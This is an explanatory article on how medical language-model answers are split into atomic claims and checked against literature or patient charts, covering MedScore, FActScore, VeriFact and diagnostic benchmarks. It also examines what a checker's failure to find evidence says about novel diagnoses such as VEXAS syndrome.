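# Claim decomposition for medical reasoning that goes beyond published evidence

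## How medical answers are split into claims and checked

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions in long, fluent prose, and a wrong answer reads much like a right one. A common way to check an answer, which researchers call decompose-then-verify, is to break it into atomic claims and look each one up. An atomic claim makes one assertion that a reader could judge true or false on its own. A verifier, usually a second language model and sometimes a person, judges each claim after reading passages from the published record, which here means the papers, guidelines, textbooks and case reports that a verifier could in principle retrieve.

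Claim-by-claim checking suits claims that somebody has already written down, but much medical reasoning goes further. A physician may combine known facts into a conclusion that nobody has published, or treat a patient whose condition appears in only a handful of case reports. Physicians also draw up differential diagnoses, ranked lists of the conditions that could explain one patient's findings, and the list for a new patient won't be in any journal. How much the method can help with such reasoning depends on details of the procedure, which are easiest to see in an ordinary answer.

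### One answer, step by step

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a question from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public. A massage therapist with cysts in both wrists wants them removed and hopes recovery won't take too long. A chatbot replies that after the surgery, most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks away from physically demanding jobs, such as massage therapy. It adds that the therapist should check with the surgeon.

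A language model first splits the sentence about time off, using a prompt that contains worked examples of good splits. Here it returns two claims, that most surgeons recommend those weeks off after ganglion removal surgery and that massage therapy counts as a physically demanding job. Each claim has to make sense outside the conversation, so the model replaces "the surgery", which doesn't identify the operation, with the operation's name. It also removes the reply's opening words, "Based on their knowledge", because they would make the claim partly about what some doctor knows.

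In the next step, retrieval, a search program compares the claim with a medical corpus (abstracts from the PubMed index, the StatPearls clinical reference, textbooks) and returns the ten closest passages. Huang and colleagues originally included Wikipedia too, but removed it after noticing that searches occasionally returned the plots of medical television dramas and films.

The verifier then checks the claim against the ten passages and labels it true or false. It labeled the claim about recovery time false, with the stated reason that the passages contained no general recommendation of that length. Some checkers have a separate no-evidence label for cases like this, where the passages neither support nor refute the claim, but MedScore has only the two labels. A true claim scores 1 and a false one 0, and the reply's score is the average across its claims. If the claim about massage therapy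 is labeled true, this sentence scores 0.5. A typical reply in the dataset yields about twelve claims.

### FActScore and its assumptions

The procedure took this form in the work of Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who had nothing medical in mind. They asked language models for short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. They chose a unit smaller than the sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, which left no fair verdict for the sentence as a whole. For an answer *y* and a trusted source *C*, the score is

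*f(y)* = (number of atomic claims in *y* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of atomic claims in *y*)

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the prompts that it does not decline to answer. Human annotators worked through biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure, so its errors clustered where there was least to read about the subject. The human work cost about four dollars per biography. Min and colleagues therefore built an automated version, with retrieval and a language model as verifier, whose estimates came within 2% of the human scores.

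The formula rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim carries equal weight, and the contents of the source do not conflict with one another. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting all three. Medical advice falls far short, since guidelines disagree and reasonable physicians can read one trial in two ways. Equal weighting is probably the worst fit, because in a reply about chest pain, a remark that aspirin is cheap would count as much as a remark that the patient can safely stay at home.

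Min and colleagues also point out that the score measures precision but not recall, so an answer loses no points for omissions. This is a minor flaw when scoring biographies, but a medical answer can score 100% while leaving out a warning the patient needed.

### What MedScore changed

A prompt designed to split biographies into claims handles doctors' answers badly. Sentences in a biography, such as "Michael Collins was a pilot", tend to make sense on their own, but doctors set conditions, give instructions, offer sympathy and refer back to what the patient has just told them. An earlier version of *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence advising that, if some tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist who knows them better. FActScore's prompt split this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and they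 may recommend a specialist. The first two present the condition as fact and the third leaves it out, so a verifier could judge all three without checking the advice.

Huang and colleagues classified the failures that occur when medical answers are split into claims. Some claims can't be verified because they describe the encounter or console the patient. Others add information that wasn't in the original sentence, omit a condition, remain phrased as commands, depend on missing context, or repeat another claim. The last category is information that is left out of the claims. The MedScore prompt includes ten worked examples and instructions for avoiding these failures, and the model that splits each sentence also sees the surrounding text. MedScore then checks the claims against a medical corpus instead of Wikipedia.

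Two annotators then labelled the claims that each method extracted from ten replies. FActScore's prompt produced 212 claims, of which 17% were valid. MedScore produced 86, of which 74.4% were valid. VeriScore, a 2024 method with a specially trained splitting model, produced 24, of which 22 were valid, but it extracted nothing from 44 of the 300 replies in the full dataset. The sample is small, and the annotators graded for the same faults that the MedScore prompt warns against, which must favour MedScore somewhat, but the gap between 17% and 74% is too wide for that to explain all of it.

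MedScore only partly fixes this problem, as about one in ten of its claims still lacked a condition or qualifier from the original sentence. In another example, a member of the public answering a question on Yahoo had heard of people using laxatives to lose weight and advised against it. MedScore extracted the claim that the answer mentions laxatives as a method for weight loss, which is accurate but omits the warning.

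Scores also depend heavily on the splitter and verifier. When GPT-4o judged the 300 replies from its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training, rather than from retrieved passages), they averaged 32% with FActScore's claims and 77% with MedScore's. OpenBioLLM, a model tuned for medicine, gave the same MedScore claims 96%, largely because it passed nearly everything. Checking MedScore's claims against retrieved passages gave 70%. The replies were doctors' answers that a language model had expanded, and about 95% of the claims agreed with the doctor's original text. Huang and colleagues attribute wrongly failed claims mainly to searches that found no passage to support a true claim.

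### Supervising a model that knows more than its checker

Retrieval lets a person with no medical training rely on the published judgement of experts. Without it, the checker faces the problem of scalable oversight, which is how a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a more capable AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with a medical example that it takes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and describes as purely illustrative. A model such as GPT-3 has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but it has also memorised outdated and debunked research and much uninformed social media. The question is whether a group of non-clinicians could get it to give only appropriate advice without ever consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

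As a first attempt, they suggest asking the question in many different ways and accepting only the answers that the model gives consistently and supports with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. They add that this might well fail in places, since a model can be consistently wrong.

The ban on clinicians and books is part of an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than a group of experts. The experts take no part until the end, when they judge how well the participants did. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version that used exam questions and reading comprehension instead of medical advice, and an answer key instead of experts. People who could talk to an unreliable chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

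It would make no sense to bar someone checking an answer about wrist surgery from reading the literature. But when no publication contains the claim, the checker can't look it up, and is in the same position as Bowman's non-clinicians, who weren't allowed to consult the literature. Sandwiching also requires experts who are more capable than the model and can judge the answer afterwards. Medicine had plenty of them in 2022, but two papers published in *Science* in 2026 suggest that there are now fewer for diagnosis from written records.

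### Models at the level of physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, April 2026) reports six experiments that tested OpenAI's o1 series against physicians, five of them using written cases. One used 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series in which physicians reason through hard cases in print. The o1-preview model included the correct diagnosis in its differential 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Some of these cases may have been in the model's training data, but its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

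The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians in internal medicine received the same text from each record at three successive stages, and each wrote a differential of at most five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from o1, and they could rarely guess which ones did. The table gives the share of patients whose list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

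| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available, and was no longer statistically significant by the time patients were admitted. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Michigan Public, in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, was more guarded in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He said the task was to write a second-opinion differential diagnosis, without making real-time decisions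 or managing a patient. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and its sample of two internists is small.

The study's most striking result deserves less trust. On five cases about managing patients, o1-preview scored a median of 89%, while physicians with conventional resources scored 34%. A critic writing as allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring adds up points over 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a long list scores higher than a focused answer. The emergency comparison is less open to this complaint because everyone had the same five slots to fill. Gains elsewhere were uneven; for example, the model was not significantly better than physicians at naming the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

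In ordinary practice, physicians have to gather the facts of a case themselves. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft preprint, turned 304 of the journal's conference cases into a test of how a diagnostician gathers information. According to the abstract, the physician or AI system starts from a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A gatekeeper model holds the case file and releases a finding only in response to a direct request. Every test has a price, so the benchmark records cost as well as accuracy. Microsoft's own entrant, MAI-DxO, is a program that uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians, some proposing diagnoses and others choosing tests or looking for inconsistencies.

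An expanded study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, according to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system got 83.2% of the 304 journal cases right, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. KultureGeek reports 22% for physicians without references, so access to books and the internet cuts the system's lead from nearly fourfold to a little over twofold. On 325 emergency encounters from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of anonymised hospital records, the system reached 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. These were simulations from existing files, and the gatekeeper could make up a plausible result if a file lacked one for a requested test. Microsoft has announced a prospective study with patients at Beth Israel.

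All of these accuracy figures required a correct diagnosis to compare against. For the conference cases, the journal had published one. For the Boston patients, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reports that two physicians read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. The same two physicians then graded the lists. For the MIMIC encounters, the answer was the diagnosis on file, which was sometimes wrong. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*.

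An answer sheet is the right way to test whether a model performs at the level of an expert, but there isn't one yet when the patient is at the triage desk and the follow-up visits are still to come. At that stage, o1's list missed the diagnosis in about a third of the patients, and a doctor using one of those lists would have had no answer sheet to check whether this patient was among them.

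## Medical claims that no publication can settle

A doctor in triage can look up which conditions cause chest pain, but not which of them this patient has. Publications also can't settle many claims about very rare conditions, or novel syntheses (new conclusions drawn from published facts). A search for any of these finds no answer, but a search can also find no answer because it missed a relevant publication.

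### Missing from the search or missing from the record

Searches can miss evidence for ordinary reasons, such as limits on date, language and type of study. In *Vacuolated Marrow Cytopenias from Copper Deficiency to UBA1-Mutant VEXAS*, Takami, Uchino and colleagues (2025) reviewed the causes of vacuoles, small bubbles inside cells, in bone marrow. With a medical librarian's help, they searched three databases for papers from the end of 2020 onwards. To find older work on copper deficiency, one of the causes, they followed citations backwards and searched by hand, which turned up three more series of patients. They excluded single-case reports, studies of children and anything not in English. These limits are reasonable for a review, but a program using them would find no support for a claim that rests on a case report from 2008.

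If the evidence exists, a good enough search can find it and settle whether the claim holds, but better retrieval doesn't help when nobody has done the study.

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) came across many such claims when they asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit against abstracts of randomized trials, ten per claim. In the last round, all five experts judged the same five claims, and in 20 of the 25 judgments they found no relevant abstract, even though an automatic filter had already removed claims it classified as untestable by trials. One of the claims was that grapefruit changes how two epilepsy drugs work.

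Discussions with the experts produced four reasons why a trial may never exist. The claim may not involve a treatment, the trial may be unethical (if it made people smoke, for example), recruiting patients with the right combination of condition and treatment may be impractical, or the result may be of no use to medicine. However, the experts saw only trial abstracts. Other research, such as a laboratory study of how the drugs are broken down, could still provide evidence about the grapefruit claim.

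### What makes each kind of claim true

Whether a diagnosis is true depends on the state of one person's body. Only the people who examine the patient, order the tests and watch how the illness develops could know whether it is correct, and they may not know for months. They can learn what is likely from research on similar patients, but that research can't confirm or rule out the diagnosis in this one.

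A claim about a rare condition is true if it holds for the people who have the condition, most of whom nobody has written about. Specialists at a large centre are best placed to know, though each may have seen only a handful of cases. For example, physicians had reported about a thousand cases of relapsing polychondritis, a disease in which cartilage becomes repeatedly inflamed, by 2018, according to *Relapsing Polychondritis Associated With Thyroid Carcinoma*. Shimizu, Yamano and colleagues (2018) report in *Relapsing polychondritis patients were divided into three subgroups* that 8.5% of patients in a French series and 2.1% in their own Japanese survey also had myelodysplastic syndrome, in which the bone marrow makes defective blood cells. The disease may differ between the two countries, or the two groups may have collected their cases differently (the Japanese figures came from a questionnaire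 sent to physicians). A doctor can't get a firm estimate of one patient's risk from either figure.

A novel synthesis is a claim about how facts are connected, and it can be false even if each fact is correct. When a person or a model first proposes one, nobody knows whether it is true. Once someone finds out and publishes the result, it becomes an ordinary claim that a checker can look up, so whether a claim counts as a novel synthesis depends on the date.

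### The patient's chart as the reference

Diagnostic reasoning starts from facts about the patient, and a checker can look up many of these in the medical chart. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe a system that does this in *VeriFact*. They checked discharge summaries for 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records, looking only at the part that recounts the hospital stay. Each patient had two summaries, one written by doctors and one written by a language model from the notes.

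VeriFact checks a summary much as MedScore checks a reply, except that it searches the patient's own notes, retrieving up to 50 statements for each claim. It labels each claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. In one example, a summary included the claim that doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man because of worsening septic shock. Nurses had noted at the time that the tube was for a procedure and came out soon afterwards, information that no journal would contain, so VeriFact labelled the claim Not Supported.

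To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. On atomic claims from the model-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus 88.8% of the time, about as often as clinicians agreed with one another (88.5%). When it checked whole sentences, it matched the consensus 92.7% of the time. Most of this agreement was on claims that the notes plainly support. Where at least one clinician had chosen Not Supported, the clinicians agreed with each other only about a third of the time, so the benchmark is least reliable on the claims where a checker would be most useful.

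Agreement was also lower on the summaries doctors had written. For atomic claims it was 79.2%, even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels. The doctors had drawn on bedside conversations and notes from other wards, neither of which was in the database.

A chart can therefore confirm that a man's ears were inflamed on Tuesday, but it can't confirm why. VeriFact treats the chart as both true and complete, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that real charts contain misdiagnoses, some of which stay in old notes after a doctor has corrected them. If a physician has written down the wrong diagnosis, VeriFact will find support for it. If nobody has thought of the right diagnosis, VeriFact will probably label it Not Addressed. Chung and colleagues explain that this label covers both hallucinations and new information that a clinician wants to add to the record, so a correct new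 diagnosis and an invented one would get the same label.

### An imagined answer from 2019

VEXAS syndrome is a severe inflammatory disease that mainly affects older men. No doctor could have looked it up in 2019, because Beck, Ferrada and colleagues first described it in October 2020, in *Somatic Mutations in UBA1 and Severe Adult-Onset Autoinflammatory Disease* (*New England Journal of Medicine*). The name stands for vacuoles, E1 enzyme, X-linked, autoinflammatory, somatic. VEXAS results from a somatic mutation, which a person acquires during life instead of inheriting. The mutation arises in blood stem cells and damages UBA1, a gene on the X chromosome that encodes the E1 enzyme. Cells need this enzyme to attach a small tag called ubiquitin to other proteins, which among other things marks them for breakdown. Blood cells with the mutation set off inflammation throughout the body.

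Suppose that in 2019 a doctor had asked a language model about a man in his late sixties who, though nobody knew it, had this disease. Both the patient and the answer are imagined. The answer contains seven claims:

1. The man has inflamed cartilage in his ears and nose, macrocytic anaemia (too few red blood cells, and those too large) and vacuoles in the marrow cells that develop into blood cells.
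2. Inflamed cartilage is associated with marrow disease.
3. The known causes of such vacuoles include copper deficiency, heavy drinking and Pearson syndrome, a rare childhood disease.
4. Blood stem cells acquire mutations with age.
5. Men have only one X chromosome, so a single mutation in a gene on it can be enough to cause disease.
6. One acquired mutation in an X-linked gene explains everything that is wrong with this man.
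7. Sequencing his blood cells will show the mutation.

Claim 1 can be checked against his chart. Claim 2 had been in print since at least 2001, when a French series of 200 patients with relapsing polychondritis included cases of myelodysplastic syndrome. In a later French series, which Shimizu and colleagues compare with their own survey, a subgroup with many such cases had the worst outcomes.

Claim 3 was in print by August 2019. *Vacuolization in Myeloid and Erythroid Precursors in a Child with Menkes Disease* (Sayın, Ünal and colleagues, 2019) described a five-year-old boy with an inherited copper deficiency and vacuoles in his marrow cells, and cited papers from 1988, 1994 and 2008 for the three causes. A checker would have been right to pass the claim, but only because of the word "known". *Vacuolization of hematopoietic precursors* (Gurnari, Pagliuca and colleagues, 2021) added zinc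 poisoning, antibiotics, myelodysplasia and VEXAS itself to the list. A doctor in 2019 who took the shorter list as complete and ruled out each cause would have had no explanation left.

For claim 4, Beck and colleagues cite papers from 2015 and 2017 on the mutated families of blood cells that become common in old age. They cite no source for claim 5, which is textbook genetics. Later cases support it. The women with VEXAS mentioned in *VEXAS syndrome is characterized by inflammasome activation and monocyte dysregulation* had blood cells with only one X chromosome.

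Only part of the idea behind claim 6 was in print. *It just takes one*, a 2017 article cited by Beck and colleagues, is about acquired mutations in autoinflammatory diseases, in which the immune system causes inflammation without an infection. Nobody had published the idea that such a mutation in an X-linked gene could account for inflamed cartilage, anaemia and vacuoles together. Claim 6 belongs to all three kinds because it is a novel synthesis about one man with a condition that had no case reports. Since 2020 a checker has been able to look up the general part, but not the part about this man. Claim 7 is a prediction about him that a laboratory could test.

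### How Beck and colleagues found the disease

Claim 6 was right, but Beck and colleagues reached it by starting from genes rather than by reasoning from a patient like the imagined one. According to a summary in *Abstracts from the ISSAID 2021 Periodic Congress*, they hypothesized that mutations in genes that regulate ubiquitin might define new rheumatic diseases. They searched more than 800 such genes in the DNA sequences of 2,560 people with unexplained inflammation or other undiagnosed disorders, and found three men with mutations at the same point in UBA1.

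All three men seemed to carry both a normal and a mutated copy of the gene, although men usually have only one copy. This was because each man had a mixture of normal and mutated cells, so he must have acquired the mutation after conception. Beck and colleagues then found 15 more men with similar illnesses at the US National Institutes of Health and seven in Britain. Of the 25 men, 24 had macrocytic anaemia and 16 had inflamed cartilage. All 18 whose marrow was examined for vacuoles had them.

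The researchers also checked sequences from 141,600 people at a commercial laboratory. Only three had a large share of mutated cells, and all three were men whose inflammatory disease had begun late in life. The patients lacked one form of the enzyme, and removing its equivalent in zebrafish switched on inflammatory genes. Establishing the general part of claim 6 required all this work, which hardly anyone outside a few large research groups could have done in 2019.

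Doctors had already recorded these patients' illness under other names. Fifteen of the 25 met the criteria for relapsing polychondritis, and seven came from an existing study of that disease. VEXAS is also not especially rare. *In depth transcriptomic profiling defines a landscape of dysfunctional immune responses* cites a figure of 1 in 4,269 men over 50. In 2019 the imagined man's chart might well have listed relapsing polychondritis, and VeriFact would have marked that diagnosis as supported.

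### An equally plausible answer that would have been wrong

Another model might have given the doctor a diagnosis of copper deficiency in 2019. Sayın and colleagues had linked copper deficiency to vacuoles in marrow cells, and one of the papers they cite reported anaemia from the same cause. *The many “faces” of copper in medicine and treatment* explains that the enzyme lysyl oxidase needs copper to strengthen the collagen in connective tissue, including cartilage. A lack of copper would therefore explain the man's whole illness, because it would make his marrow fail and also weaken his cartilage, which would then become damaged and inflamed.

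The weak step is from weakened cartilage to inflamed cartilage, since a lack of the enzyme shows up as slack skin and collagen. But claim 6 had a weak step too, because nothing in claims 2 to 5 pointed specifically to the X chromosome. The copper answer would have done about as well as the VEXAS answer if each claim had been checked separately. Takami and colleagues found that the vacuoles are similar in size and number in both conditions, so a microscope wouldn't have distinguished them either. The doctor's choice between the two answers would have mattered, because copper supplements cure copper deficiency, whereas ten of the 25 men died of VEXAS or of complications of its treatment.

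The VEXAS answer was picked as an example of what models can do because it turned out to be right, and the copper answer would not have been picked. The example therefore doesn't show how often such leaps succeed. Even after VEXAS was known, Gurnari and colleagues found it in only two of 24 cases with vacuoles in the marrow, so a doctor who diagnosed VEXAS from vacuoles alone would have been wrong in the other 22. Beck and colleagues tested men who also had the inflammation and the blood abnormalities, and found the mutation in 14 of 18. But they knew which men to test because they had already found the mutation in the first three.

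## What a retrieval-based checker reports when it finds nothing

In 2019, a checker that could search both the chart and the literature would have found support for the first five claims of the VEXAS answer but nothing on the diagnosis or the prediction about sequencing. The checker's design would have determined what it reported about those two claims, and could have changed the answer's score by almost 30 percentage points.

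### Four possible outputs

MedScore has only two labels, so it must label an unsupported claim false. A separate "no evidence" label lowers the score just as much under a formula like FActScore's, which counts only supported claims. A checker can also abstain and leave the claim out of the score, or its verifier can guess from parametric knowledge. The table shows what happens to an answer with five supported claims and two for which the search found nothing.

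| Output for the two claims | Score of the answer |
|---|---|
| Refuted | 5 of 7, or 71% |
| No evidence, counted as unsupported | 5 of 7, or 71% |
| Abstention, with both claims left out | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| A guess from parametric knowledge | 71% to 100%, depending on the guess |

A score of 100% would mislead readers because nobody has checked the answer's main conclusion. A score of 71% would also mislead them, because an answer with two claims that trials have disproved would get the same score.

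Some checkers refute a claim for lack of support even when they have another option. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 718 claims that the expert curators of scientific databases had accepted or rejected, such as whether one protein activates another. Given five retrieved abstracts per claim and the option to answer "uncertain", Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the curators on 52.2% of 406 claims from molecular biology. It refuted too many because it treated a lack of support as refutation.

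Models also differ in how readily they guess. When judging claims about planets outside the solar system without search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 89% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3%. Gemini's verdicts matched the curators' on 46% of the claims, partly because Ai and colleagues had removed claims that a model could answer correctly from memory. A guess may well be right, but it gives the reader no source to check. If the model checking the claim also wrote the answer, it may repeat its own mistake.

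### The MedExpert test

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind MedScore, compares a checker's outputs with clinicians' judgements. It uses MedExpert, a dataset of 540 questions about mental health and pregnancy with long answers in which clinicians had highlighted false statements. MedScore split the answers into 27,751 claims. For each claim, a retriever (the search program) fetched ten passages from a corpus of 30.3 million, and a verifier labelled the claim Supported, Refuted, No Evidence, or Ambiguous (for conflicting passages). The verifier was instructed to use only these passages.

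Clinicians don't always agree on what counts as an error, so five of them reviewed the 225 sentences that the original annotators had flagged. They kept 86 as factual errors. The other 139 included sentences that merely left something out and sentences that had received a general comment. The clinicians could see the verifiers' verdicts during the review, which may have made the verifiers look slightly better than they are.

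The next table gives the results on these 225 sentences for the strongest retriever, Qwen3, with GPT-5.4 as the verifier. Recall is the share of the 86 errors that the checker flagged, and precision is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error.

| Labels that count as an error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Refuted or No Evidence | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Refuted, No Evidence or Ambiguous | 55.8% | 47.1% |

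Counting No Evidence as an error raised recall a good deal for a modest loss of precision, but flagging the same number of extra sentences at random would have done nearly as well. When the percentages are converted back into sentences, Refuted alone flagged 39, of which 22 contained errors. Adding No Evidence flagged 38 more, of which 14 (37%) contained errors. Of the 148 sentences that neither label flagged, 50 (34%) contained errors. In the full dataset, clinicians had flagged only about 2% of all sentences, and the published scores imply that about 2% of the sentences added by No Evidence were wrong.

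How often the checker found nothing also depended heavily on the retriever. On the same claims and corpus, the No Evidence share was 26% with MedCPT, a retriever trained on PubMed searches, and 8% with Qwen3, a general-purpose one. Most of the difference went to Supported, which rose from 65% to 78%. Recall counting only Refuted verdicts rose from 19.8% to 25.6%, which chance could explain.

A verifier can label a claim Supported when the passages don't support it, so a smaller No Evidence share isn't necessarily an improvement. Only 14.5% of Qwen3's passages were high quality on every measure, including whether they covered the right patients and bore directly on the claim. The verifier labelled every claim Supported for 38 of the 86 sentences with errors.

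Searching the web instead of the fixed corpus lowered recall to between 15.1% and 17.4%. One answer included the claim that dizziness upon standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. A clinician had objected that orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis and not just dizziness. The medical corpus returned definitions of the condition as a drop in blood pressure, and the verifier correctly refuted the claim. Google returned a UCLA Health page that put "orthostatic hypotension" in brackets after "feeling dizzy when standing up", and the verifier accepted the claim.

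Using a stronger verifier did not solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues tried six, and the oldest and smallest, Mistral Small 3, had the highest recall at 34.9%. But its reasoning was sound in only 64% of the cases they examined, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer used eight times as many tokens and found no more errors. All these figures are uncertain because there were only 86 errors to find, and the 25.6% recall could plausibly be anything from 17.5% to 35.7%.

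MedExpert uses ordinary patient questions, such as ones about epidurals or the dose of Prozac, so the study doesn't measure how checkers handle novel reasoning. It does show that an empty search means little even on subjects with a large literature, where it should be most informative.

### Missing passages and missing studies

Sometimes the checker finds nothing because its search missed relevant evidence. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how much of the information needed for an answer a typical search finds. They used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had a reference answer divided into statements that any correct answer must include. MedCPT retrieved 16 passages for each question, and 18 medical experts and trainees compared the passages with the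 statements.

Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and together they supported 33% of the required statements. They supported only 26% on the exam-style questions, which describe a patient at length and so come closer to diagnosis. All these statements came from reference answers, so a checker using the same passages would have found no support for about two thirds of what a correct answer had to contain. MedScore should do better because it searches for each claim separately, whereas Kim and colleagues searched once per question.

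In other cases nobody has produced the evidence. HealthFC is a dataset of 750 health claims based on questions from the public, which medical experts checked against clinical trials and systematic reviews. They found enough evidence to support 202 claims and refute 125, but no conclusive evidence on the other 423 (56%). These were everyday claims about subjects such as nutrition and exercise, and experts did the searching, so a better search program wouldn't have settled many of the unresolved claims.

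Researchers often drop unresolved claims when they test checkers. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) uses only the 327 HealthFC claims with a clear answer, which makes scoring simpler. But accuracy on those claims can't show whether a checker would have correctly reported that the other 423 were unresolved.

### What an empty search says about a claim

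How much an empty search should lower confidence in a claim depends on how likely the search was to find something. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the claim is true. Let *a* be the chance that the checker finds support if the claim is true, and *b* the chance that it finds a refutation if the claim is false. Assume for now that it never finds support for a false claim or a refutation of a true one. A true claim then returns nothing with probability 1 − *a*, and a false one with probability 1 − *b*. Bayes' rule gives

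P(true | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

Suppose a claim is about a common drug that many trials have studied, with *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5. Finding nothing lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.80 to 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, because somebody would almost certainly have published the evidence if it were true.

For a question that hardly anyone has studied, *a* might be 0.05 and *b* 0.02. The result is then 0.76 ÷ 0.956, or about 0.795, barely lower than the 0.80 before the search. Hardly anyone had studied the claim that one acquired mutation explained everything wrong with the man in 2019, or the rival claim about copper. The checker's failure to find anything therefore gave almost no reason to doubt either claim or to prefer one to the other.

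Finding nothing can even count in a claim's favour. Suppose the claim is that a drug millions of people take doesn't cause blindness. Few researchers would publish a paper to confirm this, but if it were false, reports of blindness would probably have appeared by now. With *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.9 and the same *p*, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.97. The size of the change depends on the ratio of 1 − *a* to 1 − *b*, and finding nothing is uninformative when the two are about equal.

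The chance of finding support for a true claim (*a*) and the chance of refuting a false one (*b*) seem to have been about equal in MedExpert, where sentences with a No Evidence verdict were wrong hardly more often than the rest. Rough values from two studies agree with this. Kim and colleagues' search supported 0.33 of required statements, and Huang and colleagues' checker refuted 0.26 of errors. If we use these as *a* and *b*, a claim with a prior probability of 0.80 of being true falls only to 0.78 when the checker finds nothing. The values come from different questions and retrievers, so they only illustrate the point. The simple formula also ignores the fact that checkers sometimes find support for false claims, as they did for the 38 sentences with errors that passed as Supported.

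Readers can't tell from a label such as No Evidence which of these situations applies. A checker could also report how much it found on the general question. Finding forty trials of a drug, none of which mentions the claimed benefit, is very different from finding no trials of the drug. In the second case the probability stays close to *p*, and the search doesn't help estimate *p*.

### Whether to reject the claim or report the gap

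Many developers build checkers that don't accept a claim without support. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes one such checker, a model that labels a medical AI answer Safe only if the available information supports that judgement. It labels the answer Unsafe if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved, and it has no third label for uncertainty. The model also writes a reason next to the label, so a reader can tell whether the problem was an error or missing information.

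Such a rule makes sense when an answer goes directly to a patient, because bad advice can injure someone, language models often invent details, and a patient can't easily tell an invention from an insight. The rule would have blocked the VEXAS diagnosis in 2019, but it would also have blocked the copper diagnosis, and nobody could have known then which one to allow.

Strict versions of the rule reject many true claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and to back each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations supported every detail in only 37.1%. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure rose to 85.1%. A checker applying the strict rule would therefore have rejected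 almost half of the model's claims even though the guideline sections supported them.

A deeper objection applies to questions that nobody has studied. A checker finds no support for a claim or its opposite, so under the burden-of-proof rule it rejects both. The patient with epilepsy who asked about grapefruit still has to decide whether to eat it. If a checker rejects the claim that grapefruit affects the drugs, the patient may well conclude that grapefruit is safe, but that conclusion has no more support than the rejected claim.

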